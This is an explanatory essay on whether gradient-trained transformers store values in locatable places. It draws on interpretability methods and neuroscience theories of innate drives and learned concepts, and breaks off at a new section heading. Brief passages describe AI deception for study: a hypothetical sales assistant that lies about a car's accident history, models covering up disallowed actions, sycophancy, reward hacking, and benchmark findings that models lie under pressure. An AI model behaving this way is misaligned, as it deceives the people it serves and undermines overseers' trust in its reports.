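# Does a Uniform Learning Algorithm Make an AI's Values Easier or Harder to Localize?

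## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn grammar, chemistry, programming and politeness by the same procedure. Developers choose the procedure and the training text, and the procedure then sets billions of numerical weights. No one decides which weights will store knowledge of chemistry and which will produce a tendency to tell the truth. Interpretability researchers examine the trained network to find out. Much of their work is localization, which means identifying a limited part of a system that carries some function, from a single unit to a whole layer, and showing this by changing the part and observing the effect.

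Localizing an AI's values would have an obvious use. Suppose a car dealer runs a language model as a sales assistant. The service record in the model's input lists an accident, but the dealer has instructed the model to push for a sale, and it tells a customer that the car has a clean history. When someone asks the same model neutrally about the same record, it reports the accident. It can also write a decent essay on why honesty matters in trade. The developer wants to inspect or correct whatever produced the lie, and needs to know whether there is a particular place in the model to look for it.

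Developers already face versions of this problem. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) describes a growing need at the AI company Anthropic to investigate the root causes of misbehaviour, including attempts by models to cover up disallowed actions. Lindsey notes that these investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Reading the model's written reasoning may help less than it used to, because Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing the reasoning out.

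Some researchers assume that values are located in particular parts of a network. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) describes a search for value-sensitive attention heads. *Controllable Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Neuron-Level Editing* (2026) presents a method that sorts neurons into those that support a given value, those that oppose it and those that do neither. Whether these heads and neurons are what the car dealer's developer needs depends on how the network is built and which of several meanings of "values" is intended.

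### How a transformer is built

Nearly all of this research concerns transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector is the starting state of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer reads and updates. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares the stream to a shared memory because layers add to its contents rather than overwrite them wholesale.

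Each layer has two blocks, an attention block and a feed-forward block. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of methods for finding and changing model components, gives the update for one layer as two additions, where h is the residual stream at the layer's input:

h_mid = h + Attention(h)

h_next = h_mid + FeedForward(h_mid)

The attention block moves information between tokens. It contains many attention heads working in parallel, and each head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for every token. ("Value" here means the content a head passes along, not a moral value.) The better a token's query matches an earlier token's key, the more of the earlier token's value the head copies into the stream at the later position. In the sales conversation, attention heads can carry the word "accident" from the service record to the point where the model is composing its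 reply.

The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it into a much wider hidden layer, applies a simple nonlinear function to every hidden unit, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original width. This gives FeedForward(h) = W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where the Ws and bs are learned weights and σ is the nonlinear function. "Neuron" usually means one of the hidden units, though some papers use it for a single coordinate of the residual stream. According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), attention mainly routes and combines information, while feed-forward blocks often transform it and retrieve facts. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream into a score for every possible next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

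Each block only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth equals the initial vector plus the sum of everything written so far, and a researcher can ask how much each component contributed to a given output. In the hidden layer of a feed-forward block, the nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so a single unit can carry its own meaning. Nothing in the residual stream singles out individual coordinates in that way. A feature, meaning a property of the input or of the model's state that the network represents, can therefore lie along any direction in the space of activity, spread over thousands of coordinates, which makes it harder to find. Networks also seem to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. This would help to explain why one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The developer searching for honesty may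 therefore be looking for a unit, a head, or a direction that runs through a whole layer.

### What training changes

A new transformer has random weights. Training shows it a batch of examples and computes a loss, a number that measures how wrong its outputs were. An algorithm called backpropagation then works out the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step the other way: new weight = old weight − η × gradient, where η sets the size of the step. The rule makes no reference to subject matter. A batch of tax law and a batch of love letters adjust the same weights by the same formula. (Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their feed-forward blocks, are a partial exception.)

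In pretraining, the loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token across a very large body of text. Barez and colleagues report a fairly consistent order of learning: linguistic knowledge comes early and fast, facts accumulate slowly, and features for surface patterns form before abstract ones. Fiction, court reports and advice columns are full of lies, and representing lying helps a model predict these texts, so nobody has to teach it the concept separately.

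Post-training applies the same kind of weight update to different targets. Developers may train the model to imitate sample replies. They may ask people to compare pairs of answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Or they may use direct preference optimization (DPO), which drops the second model and raises the probability of each preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Anthropic's *Alignment* page describes the aim as a helpful, harmless and honest model with a suitable "assistant" persona. But according to Barez and colleagues, people specify how models learn, not what they learn, and many unwanted habits arise during post-training, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (collecting the reward without doing the task).

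### The tools

The simplest instrument is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activity to predict some property. For the sales assistant, they would record the residual stream during many truthful and many false replies and fit a linear formula that tells them apart. High accuracy shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. Later layers may ignore it, or the probe may be detecting something that only accompanies lying, such as a pushier tone. One check is to train the same probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the network.

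A difference-in-means direction needs even less machinery. Researchers average the activity over the truthful replies, average it over the false ones, and subtract:

v = mean(h in truthful replies) − mean(h in false replies)

The result is a direction in activity space. Projecting any new state onto it gives a rough score for how "truthful" that state is. The direction reflects every difference between the two sets of replies, so the choice of examples matters a lot.

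To test whether a direction affects a model's behaviour, researchers have to intervene on it. Ablation removes a component, or subtracts the part of the activity h that lies along the direction v: h − (h·v / ‖v‖²)v. If the model's rate of lying then changes, the direction was contributing to that behaviour. If nothing changes, the researchers have learned little, because networks often carry the same information along several routes.

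Steering adds the direction instead, h + αv, where α sets the strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tests three steering methods for honesty on Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The share of honest answers under pressure to lie rose from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, depending on the method. Gains were smaller on types of question less similar to those used to build the directions. Even effects of this size don't establish where honesty is located in the model, because an added vector can shift several features at once or produce the wanted behaviour through a pathway the model does not ordinarily use. Barez and colleagues therefore treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence, not as an explanation of the mechanism.

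Ablating thousands of components one at a time is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The researcher runs the model on two matched inputs, say the service record with the accident and the same record without it, and picks a measure M, such as the score of "yes" minus the score of "no" when the customer asks about accidents. For each component, or each connection between components, the estimated effect is

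(activity on input 1 − activity on input 2) × (gradient of M with respect to that activity)

A component scores highly when its activity differs between the two inputs and M is sensitive to that activity. Two forward runs and one backward run are enough to score every component in the network. The scores approximate a curved function with a straight line, so they can miss effects that depend on several components changing together. Careful researchers therefore confirm the top candidates by actually intervening on them.

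All these methods start from a property chosen in advance, whereas a sparse autoencoder starts from the model's activity alone. It is a second, smaller network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each state of the model as a sum of only a few of them. Its training balances a penalty for rebuilding the state inaccurately against a penalty for using too many directions at once. Researchers then label each direction based on the texts that activate it most strongly. Many of these directions are far easier to interpret than single neurons, but in a poorly tuned autoencoder 10 to 50% of them almost never activate, and a plausible label doesn't prove that the model relies on the direction.

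### Four things called values

Papers on "values" in language models may be about any of four things. In the sales assistant, the first is its ability to explain honesty. The second is an estimate, which may exist somewhere in its activity, that its reply is going badly. The third is whether it lies to the customer. The fourth is that something outside it earlier rewarded certain answers over others.

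A value concept is a representation of what a value is, regardless of who holds it. The sales assistant needs a concept of honesty to write its essay on the subject, and it would need the same concept to write a convincing swindler for a novel. A developer who finds this concept in the network has learned nothing yet about whether the model will be honest.

That depends on a disposition, the system's own tendency to choose one way across many situations. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates what a model takes to be true from what it asserts. It defines lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, with the intent that the listener accept it. The test first gives a model a motive to assert something false, then asks about the same fact several times in neutral terms and compares the answers. None of the leading models of early 2025 was plainly honest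 in more than 46% of cases, although the most capable ones had the facts right more than 70% of the time. Across 27 models, accuracy rose strongly with the computing power spent on training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). These models are now old, and the scores will have changed. The result matters for localization because, if knowledge and honesty can move in opposite directions from model to model, finding a model's knowledge does not amount to finding its honesty.

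An evaluative signal is an internal estimate of how good, true or promising something is. The clearest worked example is in *The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026), which studied Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. The study used 300 synthetic conversations in which an assistant rewrites paragraphs to satisfy a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", and receives only +1 or −1 from the user as feedback. Once the assistant has worked out the rule, there is a point in each new paragraph where it satisfies the rule. Subtracting the model's average activity before that point from its average activity after it gives a difference-in-means direction for "this is going well".

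The direction separated "before" from "after" almost perfectly on rules that were not used to build it. It also carried over to competition mathematics, where steering towards the low end made the model double back and try another approach more often, and steering towards the high end made it keep going. This is good evidence that one model has a working signal of whether it is on track, but not that the signal tracks moral value. In the sales assistant, a signal of this kind might well rise as the customer gets closer to signing, even if the assistant is lying. Jiang and colleagues also found that raising the signal on one option in a user's list did not make the assistant pick that option more often, which suggests that the signal measures the model's confidence in its own course rather than how desirable something is. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) describes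 a related finding in individual neurons, a small set of "value neurons" whose positions overlap across datasets far more than chance would produce, along with others that track prediction errors.

The reward source is the mechanism, outside the learned network, that decides what gets reinforced. It may be the human raters, the model that imitates them, or a program that checks whether code passes its tests. Inspecting the sales assistant's weights won't reveal the reward source, only the changes it caused, and one source can cause more than one kind of change. When Jiang and colleagues used DPO to train 50 copies of a model to pick a particular word from a list, they were training a disposition, but the evaluative signal changed too. The preferred word had the highest reading in 36.2% of trials after training, up from 21% before, although the training objective didn't include the signal.

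The developer with the lying sales assistant needs to correct the disposition. The concept and the signal matter because they may be inputs to it, and a search may well find one of them before it finds the disposition.

### Three answers

A uniform learning algorithm applies one learning rule to one repeated kind of circuit, whatever is being learned. Gradient descent on a stack of near-identical layers fits that description, and people have drawn opposite conclusions about whether this makes an AI's values easier or harder to localize.

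On one view, a uniform learning algorithm spreads an AI's values across the network. Everything the model learns is stored in the same weights, and the learning rule doesn't reserve a region for honesty, so the tendency to tell the truth ends up in parts that also handle grammar and arithmetic. Removing or rewriting that tendency would therefore damage grammar and arithmetic too.

The opposite view is that uniformity concentrates values. A network that can reuse what it has learned gains little from learning honesty separately for car sales, medicine and software. It would learn one shared function and use it everywhere, which would give the developer a single compact target, though perhaps a direction rather than a region.

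Uniformity alone may not determine how easy an AI's values are to localize. The same learning rule could spread values across one network and concentrate them in another, depending on the training data, the objective and any limits on how the parts connect. Even within a single model, the concept of honesty could be easy to find and the disposition to be honest much harder.

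## What a uniform learning algorithm is, in the cortex and in transformers

Suppose an engineer trains two copies of an untrained network with the same learning rule, one on recorded speech and the other on photographs. The first learns to recognise words and the second learns to recognise cats. The circuit and the learning rule were uniform, so the difference in results came from the training data.

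A learning system can be uniform in some ways and not others. It may use one learning rule throughout, repeat one circuit many times, or train all its parts on the same objective and data. None of these properties determines whether the parts will do similar jobs after training. Arguments about where an AI's values sit often go from a uniform rule and circuit to a claim about the trained system, and the steps in between need checking. Many of these arguments come from neuroscience, because the human brain is the best-studied general learner that also has values.

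### Mountcastle's proposal

The neocortex is the folded outer sheet of the mammalian brain. Its regions handle vision, hearing, movement, language and planning, yet they look surprisingly alike under a microscope. In 1978 the neurophysiologist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that they all perform much the same basic operation and do different work mainly because they connect to different things. This idea is called cortical uniformity. *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes it as the view that the neocortex is more or less one arrangement of neurons, repeated many times. On this view, a human has 2 million of these "columns" or 200 million smaller "minicolumns", depending on which unit researchers use. Jeff Hawkins, an engineer who turned to brain research, popularized the idea in his 2004 book *On Intelligence*.

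The copies differ, and Byrnes knows of nobody who thinks they are identical. Byrnes's *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026) lists the main differences. Most of the cortex has three to six layers of cells, and the visual cortex of primates has more. Layer thickness and cell shape also vary. Regions connect to each other and to the rest of the brain in a systematic pattern, and one mapping study distinguished 180 areas. Byrnes compares these differences to hyperparameters, the settings (such as learning speed) that an engineer fixes before training, and allows that different regions may have different loss functions too. On this view, a researcher who really understood how one area works would have made much progress toward understanding every other area.

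Byrnes also points out that three-layered cortex shades gradually into six-layered cortex. Two unrelated algorithms, such as one for sorting lists and one for solving logic puzzles, have no useful intermediate forms, but an engineer can gradually shrink parts of a neural network and still have a working learner at every stage. The comparison gives some support to the idea of a shared algorithm, though gradual change in anatomy is only indirect evidence about computation. Nobody has yet written down the shared algorithm in full, so how much the regions have in common remains a judgement call.

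### Universal learning against evolved modularity

Cortical uniformity bears on a broader dispute about how much of the mind is innate. Supporters of evolved modularity, including the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby and the psychologist Steven Pinker, think that evolution gave people many specialised mental programs, such as ones for recognising faces, choosing mates and watching for predators. In their view, these programs may learn, but mostly by filling in details of a design that the genes supply.

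Jacob Cannell's *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) defends nearly the opposite view. According to Cannell, the brain learns all its significant mental algorithms during life. At birth it has the machinery for learning and reward, a rough initial architecture, and a small library of simple circuits. Cannell defines a universal learning machine as a system that starts with a prior over possible models (which makes some patterns easier to learn than others), an initial utility function, and a learning algorithm, and gets everything else from experience.

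One of Cannell's arguments for a general learner is that the genome is too small to specify every connection in a large brain. Genes can do this in a brain of a thousand neurons or fewer, but the human primary visual cortex alone has around 200 million neurons, and the whole genome holds less than a gigabyte of information. Genes therefore have to encode a pattern that development repeats. Cannell admits that this consideration is hard to quantify, and a few specialised programs might still fit in the genome.

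Experiments provide more direct evidence. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of ferrets so that visual signals reached the auditory cortex. The auditory cortex then developed edge detectors like those in normal visual cortex, and the animals could use it to see, although not as well as with ordinary visual cortex. Critics have objected that the ferrets' original visual regions were still there and might have processed the signals, but this explanation is less convincing because the researchers recorded from the rewired cortex itself. The experiment shows that input can determine much of what a cortical region does, but not that every region can learn every task equally well. The weaker vision is consistent with regions being innately suited, to some degree, to particular tasks.

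Blind people provide similar evidence. Some have learned to navigate by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes. Thaler and colleagues found in 2011 that they process these echoes largely in what would otherwise be visual cortex. Others have gained a crude form of sight from a device that presents images as touch on the tongue, and the brain can hardly have evolved a module for using it.

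Anatomists have known for a century that brain regions have the same locations and functions from person to person. Cannell concedes that this looks like strong evidence for evolved modules, but much of the pattern could come from wiring. On this account, the visual cortex becomes visual because the connections from the eyes arrive there. Genes set the location through the wiring, and the region learns its function.

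Damage to particular brain regions can also remove particular abilities. Some patients lose the ability to recognise faces but keep the rest of their vision. This shows that the adult brain has specialised parts, which is consistent with both theories, because damage can destroy what a region has learned as well as what is innate. Recovery is more informative, because a general learner should be able to move a lost skill elsewhere. Infants do sometimes recover fully from brain damage, but many adults don't, and some people born with a deficit never overcome it. An extreme version of universal learning has trouble explaining these cases. A milder version can explain them by fixed wiring, or by a learning rate that falls with age.

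Evolutionary psychologists have also drawn evidence from how people reason. In the Wason selection task, people see four cards and must say which to turn over to check a rule. They do badly with an abstract rule such as "if a card shows an even number, its other side is red", but much better with "if you are drinking alcohol, you must be over 18". Cosmides and Tooby concluded that people have a built-in ability to detect cheats. Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, repeats the argument in *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals*, a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander published in January 2023. A reader then tried the task on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI language model. The model failed the standard version ten times out of ten. When the reader reworded the rule to be about hands on hot stoves, it succeeded nine times out of ten.

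The result suggests that general learning on familiar situations can produce a pattern that looks like the work of a specialised module. Nobody built a cheat detector into the language model, and a hot stove has nothing to do with cheating. A researcher who finds a specialised ability in an adult brain or a trained network therefore can't conclude that it was there at the start. Twenty informal trials prove little about the human mind, though, and people may still have a cheat detector.

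### Where transformers are uniform and where they aren't

Transformers fit the idea of a uniform learner better than the cortex does. A transformer has one update rule and one layer design throughout, and each layer applies its weights to every token in the same way, whether from a poem or a tax return.

In a comment, Byrnes divides a machine learning system into its algorithms and its learned content. In pretraining, backpropagation is the learning algorithm, the forward pass (an ordinary run of the model from input to output) is the inference algorithm, and the weights hold the learned content. Engineers wrote both algorithms and understand what they do, so only the content is hard to interpret. A transformer's uniformity is a property of its algorithms, while its values, if it has any, are part of the learned content.

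The parts of a transformer also differ from one another. Attention and feed-forward blocks do different jobs. Layers have the same form, but each has its own weights, initialized with different random numbers. An early layer receives vectors that still closely reflect individual tokens, while a late layer receives a state that dozens of earlier layers have already contributed to, and has to leave it ready for the final prediction.

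Transformers differ more sharply from the brain in how they receive their training data. Nerve fibres bring signals from the eyes to one part of the cortex and signals from the ears to another, so vision and hearing have set locations before any learning takes place. A transformer has no separate input for chemistry, or for situations in which someone might lie. All text passes through all the layers, and the whole network is trained on a single loss computed at the output. Even mixture-of-experts models usually learn where to send each token, instead of starting with one expert for chemistry and another for ethics.

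The hidden units of a feed-forward block are also interchangeable before training. Swapping two of them, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. What each unit learns to respond to therefore depends partly on the random starting weights. If honesty did end up in a handful of units, the developer of the car dealer's sales assistant couldn't expect to find it in the same units after training a new model from scratch. The visual cortex, by contrast, is at the back of the head in nearly everyone.

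| | Cortex | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rule | Probably similar throughout, with settings that vary by region | One formula for every weight |
| Circuit | Similar columns, with regional differences in layers and cells | The same two kinds of block in each layer, with separate weights |
| Objective | Possibly different training signals in different regions | One loss for the whole network, which changes between stages of training |
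| Training data | Each region has its own inputs | All text passes through every layer |
| Result | Specialised regions in similar places across people | Varies, and only experiments on the trained model can show how |

The cortical evidence therefore applies only partly to language models. The ferret experiments show that a general learner can acquire a specialised function in a definite place, but the experimenters chose that place when they rerouted the sensory input. Nobody chooses where in a language model honesty is learned.

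### The Learning and Steering Subsystems

Byrnes thinks each side in the debate about innateness is roughly right about a different part of the brain. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem consists of the cortex, the cerebellum and the striatum, a structure beneath the cortex that helps to select actions and, on Byrnes's account, thoughts. He defines these areas broadly enough to include the hippocampus and part of the amygdala. Together they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. The Steering Subsystem consists mainly of the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It regulates the body, runs innate reflexes and computes the rewards from which the rest of the brain learns.

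Byrnes claims that the Learning Subsystem "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs at first help the organism no more often than chance would and become useful only through learning during life. The genes still supply the learning algorithm, the large-scale wiring and the hyperparameters, so it isn't a blank slate. Learning from scratch doesn't require uniformity, since a cortex with 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 places would still fit Byrnes's definition. But uniformity is a good reason to accept learning from scratch. If all regions of the cortex run a similar algorithm and adult regions do very different things, learning is the obvious source of the differences.

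Byrnes also draws support from the brain's fine wiring. The cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. Which nearby signals reach which granule cell seems to be random, and genetically identical fruit flies differ in the corresponding connections. If the mixing is random, the meaning of a given input isn't fixed in advance for the cells downstream, so they have to learn it. The same is largely true of an untrained transformer with random weights.

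The Steering Subsystem, by contrast, has its own simple senses, which don't depend on what the cortex has learned. In humans, the superior colliculus, part of the brainstem, seems to contain a face detector that responds to three dark blobs in a rough triangle. In mice, it has a detector for approaching birds that responds to a dark blob expanding in the upper part of the visual field. The Steering Subsystem's circuits can change a little with experience. Each time a mouse wins a fight, one connection in its hypothalamus strengthens, much as a program might increase a counter, and this makes the mouse more aggressive. Byrnes distinguishes such adjustments from learning that can fill a network with new concepts.

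The best physical evidence for the division comes from counts of cell types. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) reviews recent atlases of the mouse brain, which sort neurons into thousands of types by the genes they express. The greatest variety is in deep regions, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, rather than in the cortex, where many neuroscientists had expected it. Different parts of the cortex, striatum and cerebellum mostly contain the same cell types in slightly different proportions. As the learning regions grow, they add many neurons but few new types, whereas in the steering regions the number of types rises quickly with the number of neurons.

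Chen and Macosko compare the steering regions to the "business logic" of a company's software, the code that handles tax rules and other special cases one by one. Swallowing, for example, requires the brain to time dozens of muscles precisely and constantly check breathing, and the mechanism for this is no use for thirst. Stimulating particular groups of cells in rodents can produce thirst, itching, nausea or a state like social isolation. If these drives have dedicated cells, researchers can look for them in particular places.

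The cell counts fit Byrnes's theory well, but Chen and Macosko's interpretation is not independent support for it, because they thank Byrnes for the subsystem idea and for help with the writing. The fit is also imperfect, since their list of highly diverse regions includes the thalamus, which Byrnes sees largely as a partner in the cortex's learning. And cell types alone don't show what a region computes, because two regions with the same cell types could connect them differently.

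Some critics also object to the theory itself. Supporters of evolved modularity deny that the cortex starts out useless, and some researchers think evolution does something like pretraining, so that an animal is born with useful behaviour already in its cortex. The evidence from newborns is messy. Experts have disagreed for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue or just stick out their own at anything interesting. Even when a behaviour is real, the brainstem may be producing it, and a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn. Byrnes is confident mainly because he has used the hypothesis to explain many facts about the brain without reaching a dead end. That is a good reason to pursue a theory, but a weaker reason to believe it than a successful prediction would be.

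Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about how much the Steering Subsystem contains. Cannell thinks a few general drives, such as curiosity and a drive to keep many options open, explain most human motivation, with sexual attraction and some social instincts as the main exceptions. On this view, children learn to seek status because other people's opinions affect what they can do. Byrnes strongly believes the status drive is innate. Their views are closer than this may suggest, because Cannell accepted Byrnes's estimate that a full description of the human reward function would take thousands of lines of simplified code. The disagreement still matters for localization, because part of an innate status drive should have a fixed location in the hypothalamus or brainstem, while a learned one would be somewhere in the learned network, along with everything else children know about other people.

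### From a reward source to learned values

A learner that starts without content can't tell that making friends is good and meeting a lion is bad, because nothing in the learning algorithm favours that judgement over its reverse. To choose actions, the learner needs a separate reward source to score them. The reward source has to give useful scores before the learner knows anything, so the same learning process can't have produced it. It can have its own circuit in its own place, as the hypothalamus and brainstem do in Byrnes's account.

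Reinforcement-learning software usually has this structure. Chen and Macosko give the example of AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess. Its reward function checks who has won and returns +1 or −1, while everything the program learns about strategy is in the network. A programmer can point to the lines of code that define winning, but would find it much harder to locate the network's preference for an open file or a safe king.

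This argument applies to learners that choose actions. A system that only predicts text doesn't need a reward source, because it learns from the difference between its prediction and the actual next word. A language model can also pick up tendencies this way, by imitating people who have them, so some of what a developer would call its values may have no reward source.

A compact reward source doesn't produce compact values either. In *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an essay in Asterisk, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone gives the example of a scientist who feels ashamed after making a mistake in front of an admired colleague. The shame depends on a signal from the Steering Subsystem, but that subsystem contains no concept of a colleague or of scientific reputation. Those concepts formed in the learned part of the brain, and the genes couldn't have specified in advance which neurons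 would represent them.

Byrnes's proposed solution is a set of circuits called Thought Assessors, which may be largely in the striatum. Each one learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for laughter. At first it receives input from many neurons in the learned network. Connections that help it predict the signal survive, and the others weaken. A baby laughs when tickled because the hypothalamus detects a little danger in an otherwise safe situation. After enough experience, the laughter assessor responds to the learned patterns that precede this mix of danger and safety, and eventually an adult laughs at an awkward pause in a meeting. There may be hundreds or thousands of assessors, including one that predicts how rewarding a thought is overall.

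Cannell suggests a similar mechanism called "correlation-guided proxy matching". An innate circuit contains a crude detector for something important, such as a humanlike shape. When the detector fires, certain learned neurons tend to fire too, and the innate circuit uses this correlation to find where to connect. Neither proposal has much direct experimental support yet. Marblestone writes that the details of Byrnes's theory are far from validated, and thinks testing them could require very large brain-mapping projects. But any theory that combines innate drives with learned concepts has to explain how the two become connected.

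If Byrnes is right, a desire has several parts in different places in the brain. When someone wants to get out of debt, Byrnes places the connections that store the meaning of debt in the cortex and those that make getting out of it attractive in the striatum. The signals that originally taught the person to find some things attractive came from the hypothalamus and brainstem. The source of these signals has a fixed location, but the person learned both the concept of debt and the appeal of getting out of it. Examining only the hypothalamus would therefore not reveal that this person cares about debt.

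The learned values may also differ from what the reward source rewards. Byrnes writes in a comment that a learner with reward function X need not explicitly desire X, even if it fully understands what X is. Byrnes gives the example of evolution, which selected people for how many descendants they left, though many people who understand this don't want as many as possible. A developer with a complete description of the reward source would therefore still have to find out what values the learner acquired from it.

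For this reason Byrnes expects that an AI's goals, such as acting ethically or curing a disease, would at best be somewhere among a huge number of unlabelled learned concepts. Byrnes supports interpretability research but warns against relying on it. Some of what a network learns may be hard to describe, like the thousands of small habits that make a charismatic salesperson effective. Even if researchers could decipher any single concept with enough care, there would be millions to get through, and a system that kept learning would change while they worked. These are reasons to expect a slow and laborious search, but they don't show that the particular concepts and connections behind honesty must be scattered.

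### After training ends

A person's Steering Subsystem keeps working for life. Hunger and embarrassment, for example, still shape what a person learns at sixty. A neuroscientist can study the reward source and the learned network in the same living animal.

The reward source that scores an ordinary language model's answers during training is separate from the model and usually isn't used after release. The weights are normally fixed by then, so customers' conversations don't reinforce one reply over another unless the company collects them for a later round of training.

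Chen and Macosko compare language models to the Learning Subsystem because both improve mainly by growing larger and learning from more data. Companies then try to align the model near the end of training, with a reward model inferred from human preferences, whereas evolution gave animals an elaborate system of competing drives. Chen and Macosko suggest that alignment may be hard partly because AI systems lack a comparable objective. This is speculation, and a more elaborate reward function could still produce a learner with unexpected goals, just as some people learn to lie to make a sale despite having a full set of innate drives.

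The finished sales assistant has no part like the hypothalamus for its developer to inspect. If the reward model favoured confident sales talk over accuracy, the developer would look for a record of that preference in the company's files. The assistant may still have an internal estimate of how well things are going, like the one Jiang and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. Such an estimate is learned, so a uniform architecture doesn't reserve a place for it in the network.

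### Can motivation stay separate from the world model?

Jeff Hawkins is more optimistic that intelligence can be separated from values. He thinks that the neocortex learns a model of the world, that intelligence is having and using such a model, and that human fears and ambitions come from older parts of the brain. On this view, engineers could copy the cortex without the older parts, and the machine would have only the goals they chose to add. Hawkins compares the cortex to a map, which can show a traveller how to reach a town but has no goals of its own. If he is right, developers would know where to look for an AI's values, because they would be in a separately designed component.

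Byrnes agrees that a hardcoded reward calculator has to be distinct from a learner that starts from scratch, and that the meaning of a thought is physically distinct from its appeal. But in Byrnes's account, meaning and appeal are very closely interconnected, and the brain learns the appeal too. In a discussion of Hawkins's ideas, another participant with a background in neuroscience went further and denied that engineers could safely separate the cortex from the older structures. In this person's view, the brain consists of thousands of similar loops, each running from a patch of cortex through older regions and the cerebellum and back to the same patch. The striatum helps decide which thoughts go ahead, as well as which movements.

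The answer depends on whether a system can build and use a good world model without judging what is worth thinking about. A map doesn't need to make that judgment, because someone else reads it. But a system that plans has to choose which possibilities to explore, and one that learns by acting also has to choose what to investigate. If rewards guide those choices, they help determine what the world model contains. Engineers could still build the reward calculator as a separate component and replace it, but that wouldn't remove what the network had already learned under its influence. Cortical uniformity doesn't settle this, because a repeated cortical circuit is compatible with both Hawkins's clean division and thousands of mixed loops.

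Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and machine learning, gives learning an even larger role in human values, arguing that they are mainly concepts people acquire through language and culture. In Millidge's account, the cortex stores these concepts in webs of association, much as a language model stores the relations between words. Basic drives such as hunger matter a lot when needs go unmet. When those needs are satisfied, innate rewards become sparse, and people fall back on what their culture has taught them they should do.

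In Millidge's account, a person forms the concept of honesty while learning to predict what others say and do. A learned reward model then marks the concept as good or bad, and habits of thought turn it into reliable behaviour. These three parts roughly match the value concept, the evaluative signal and the disposition that a developer might look for in a language model. One part can also be present without the others, which would explain why people act against values they sincerely profess, or keep a habit after losing the belief behind it.

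The charge can spread from one concept to its neighbours. If people often hear a political position together with one they already like, their internal representations of the two move closer together, and they may come to like the new one without hearing an argument for it. How a person feels about honesty would then depend partly on which concepts are near it. A developer who found the concept of honesty in a network with this structure would still have to trace its connections to learn how much it influenced behaviour.

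Millidge presents the theory as speculative and expects many of its details to be wrong. Its main advantage is that it explains why conversation or a new social circle can change people's values so much. It has more difficulty explaining drives that appear in every culture, which Byrnes's theory handles better. *Orthogonality is Expensive* summarises another of Millidge's arguments, that practical systems will give up some generality for efficiency. In a fully general system, goals and core intelligence would be separate, so any goal could go with any level of ability. This separation is commonly assumed, but Millidge thinks it is too inefficient to be the normal case. If he is right, some of a system's skills may be tied to the goals it trained on, and a developer couldn't count on separating the two cleanly.

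### A uniform learner and its results

None of these theories shows that a uniform learner must produce a tangled network. A reply in the comments under *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* treats whether the learner is uniform and whether the trained network is modular as unrelated questions. If universal learning is correct, the genome builds one large learning algorithm, which gradually builds a trained model in the brain. The commenter doesn't know whether that model would be modular, and points out that universal learning would be true either way. Evolved modularity is a claim about what genes build before learning, so finding modules in an adult brain isn't enough to test it.

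Another comment in the same discussion gives an example from AI. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, has a neuron that responds to features associated with Spider-Man. The general learning procedure produced this neuron because Spider-Man appears in the data, without anyone writing code for a Spider-Man detector. This shows that a uniform learner can produce something specialised, though one neuron is not yet a module, since other parts of the network may represent Spider-Man too. Researchers have since found larger specialised parts in trained language models.

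It is less clear what determines the outcome. *Evolution of Modularity* proposes a rule from biology that systems evolve to be modular in the same ways as their environments. The optimisation method also seems to matter. According to *Introduction: what is modularity, and why should we care?*, networks evolved with genetic algorithms, which copy, mutate and select whole networks, tend to become tangled throughout. Networks from modern deep learning apparently show some modular structure. But biological evolution produced separate hearts and livers, so selection doesn't always produce tangled systems. A preference for short connections can also push a network towards separate parts. Brains have this preference because long nerve fibres take up space and energy, but an ordinary transformer has no such penalty for connecting distant units.

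If the structure of the training data determines how easily a concept can be localized, honesty is harder to localize than Spider-Man. Spider-Man has a costume and a name, and appears in a limited range of pictures. Honesty is much less distinct in the data because it comes up in almost every subject, each time mixed with the facts of that subject.

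## What it means to localize a function

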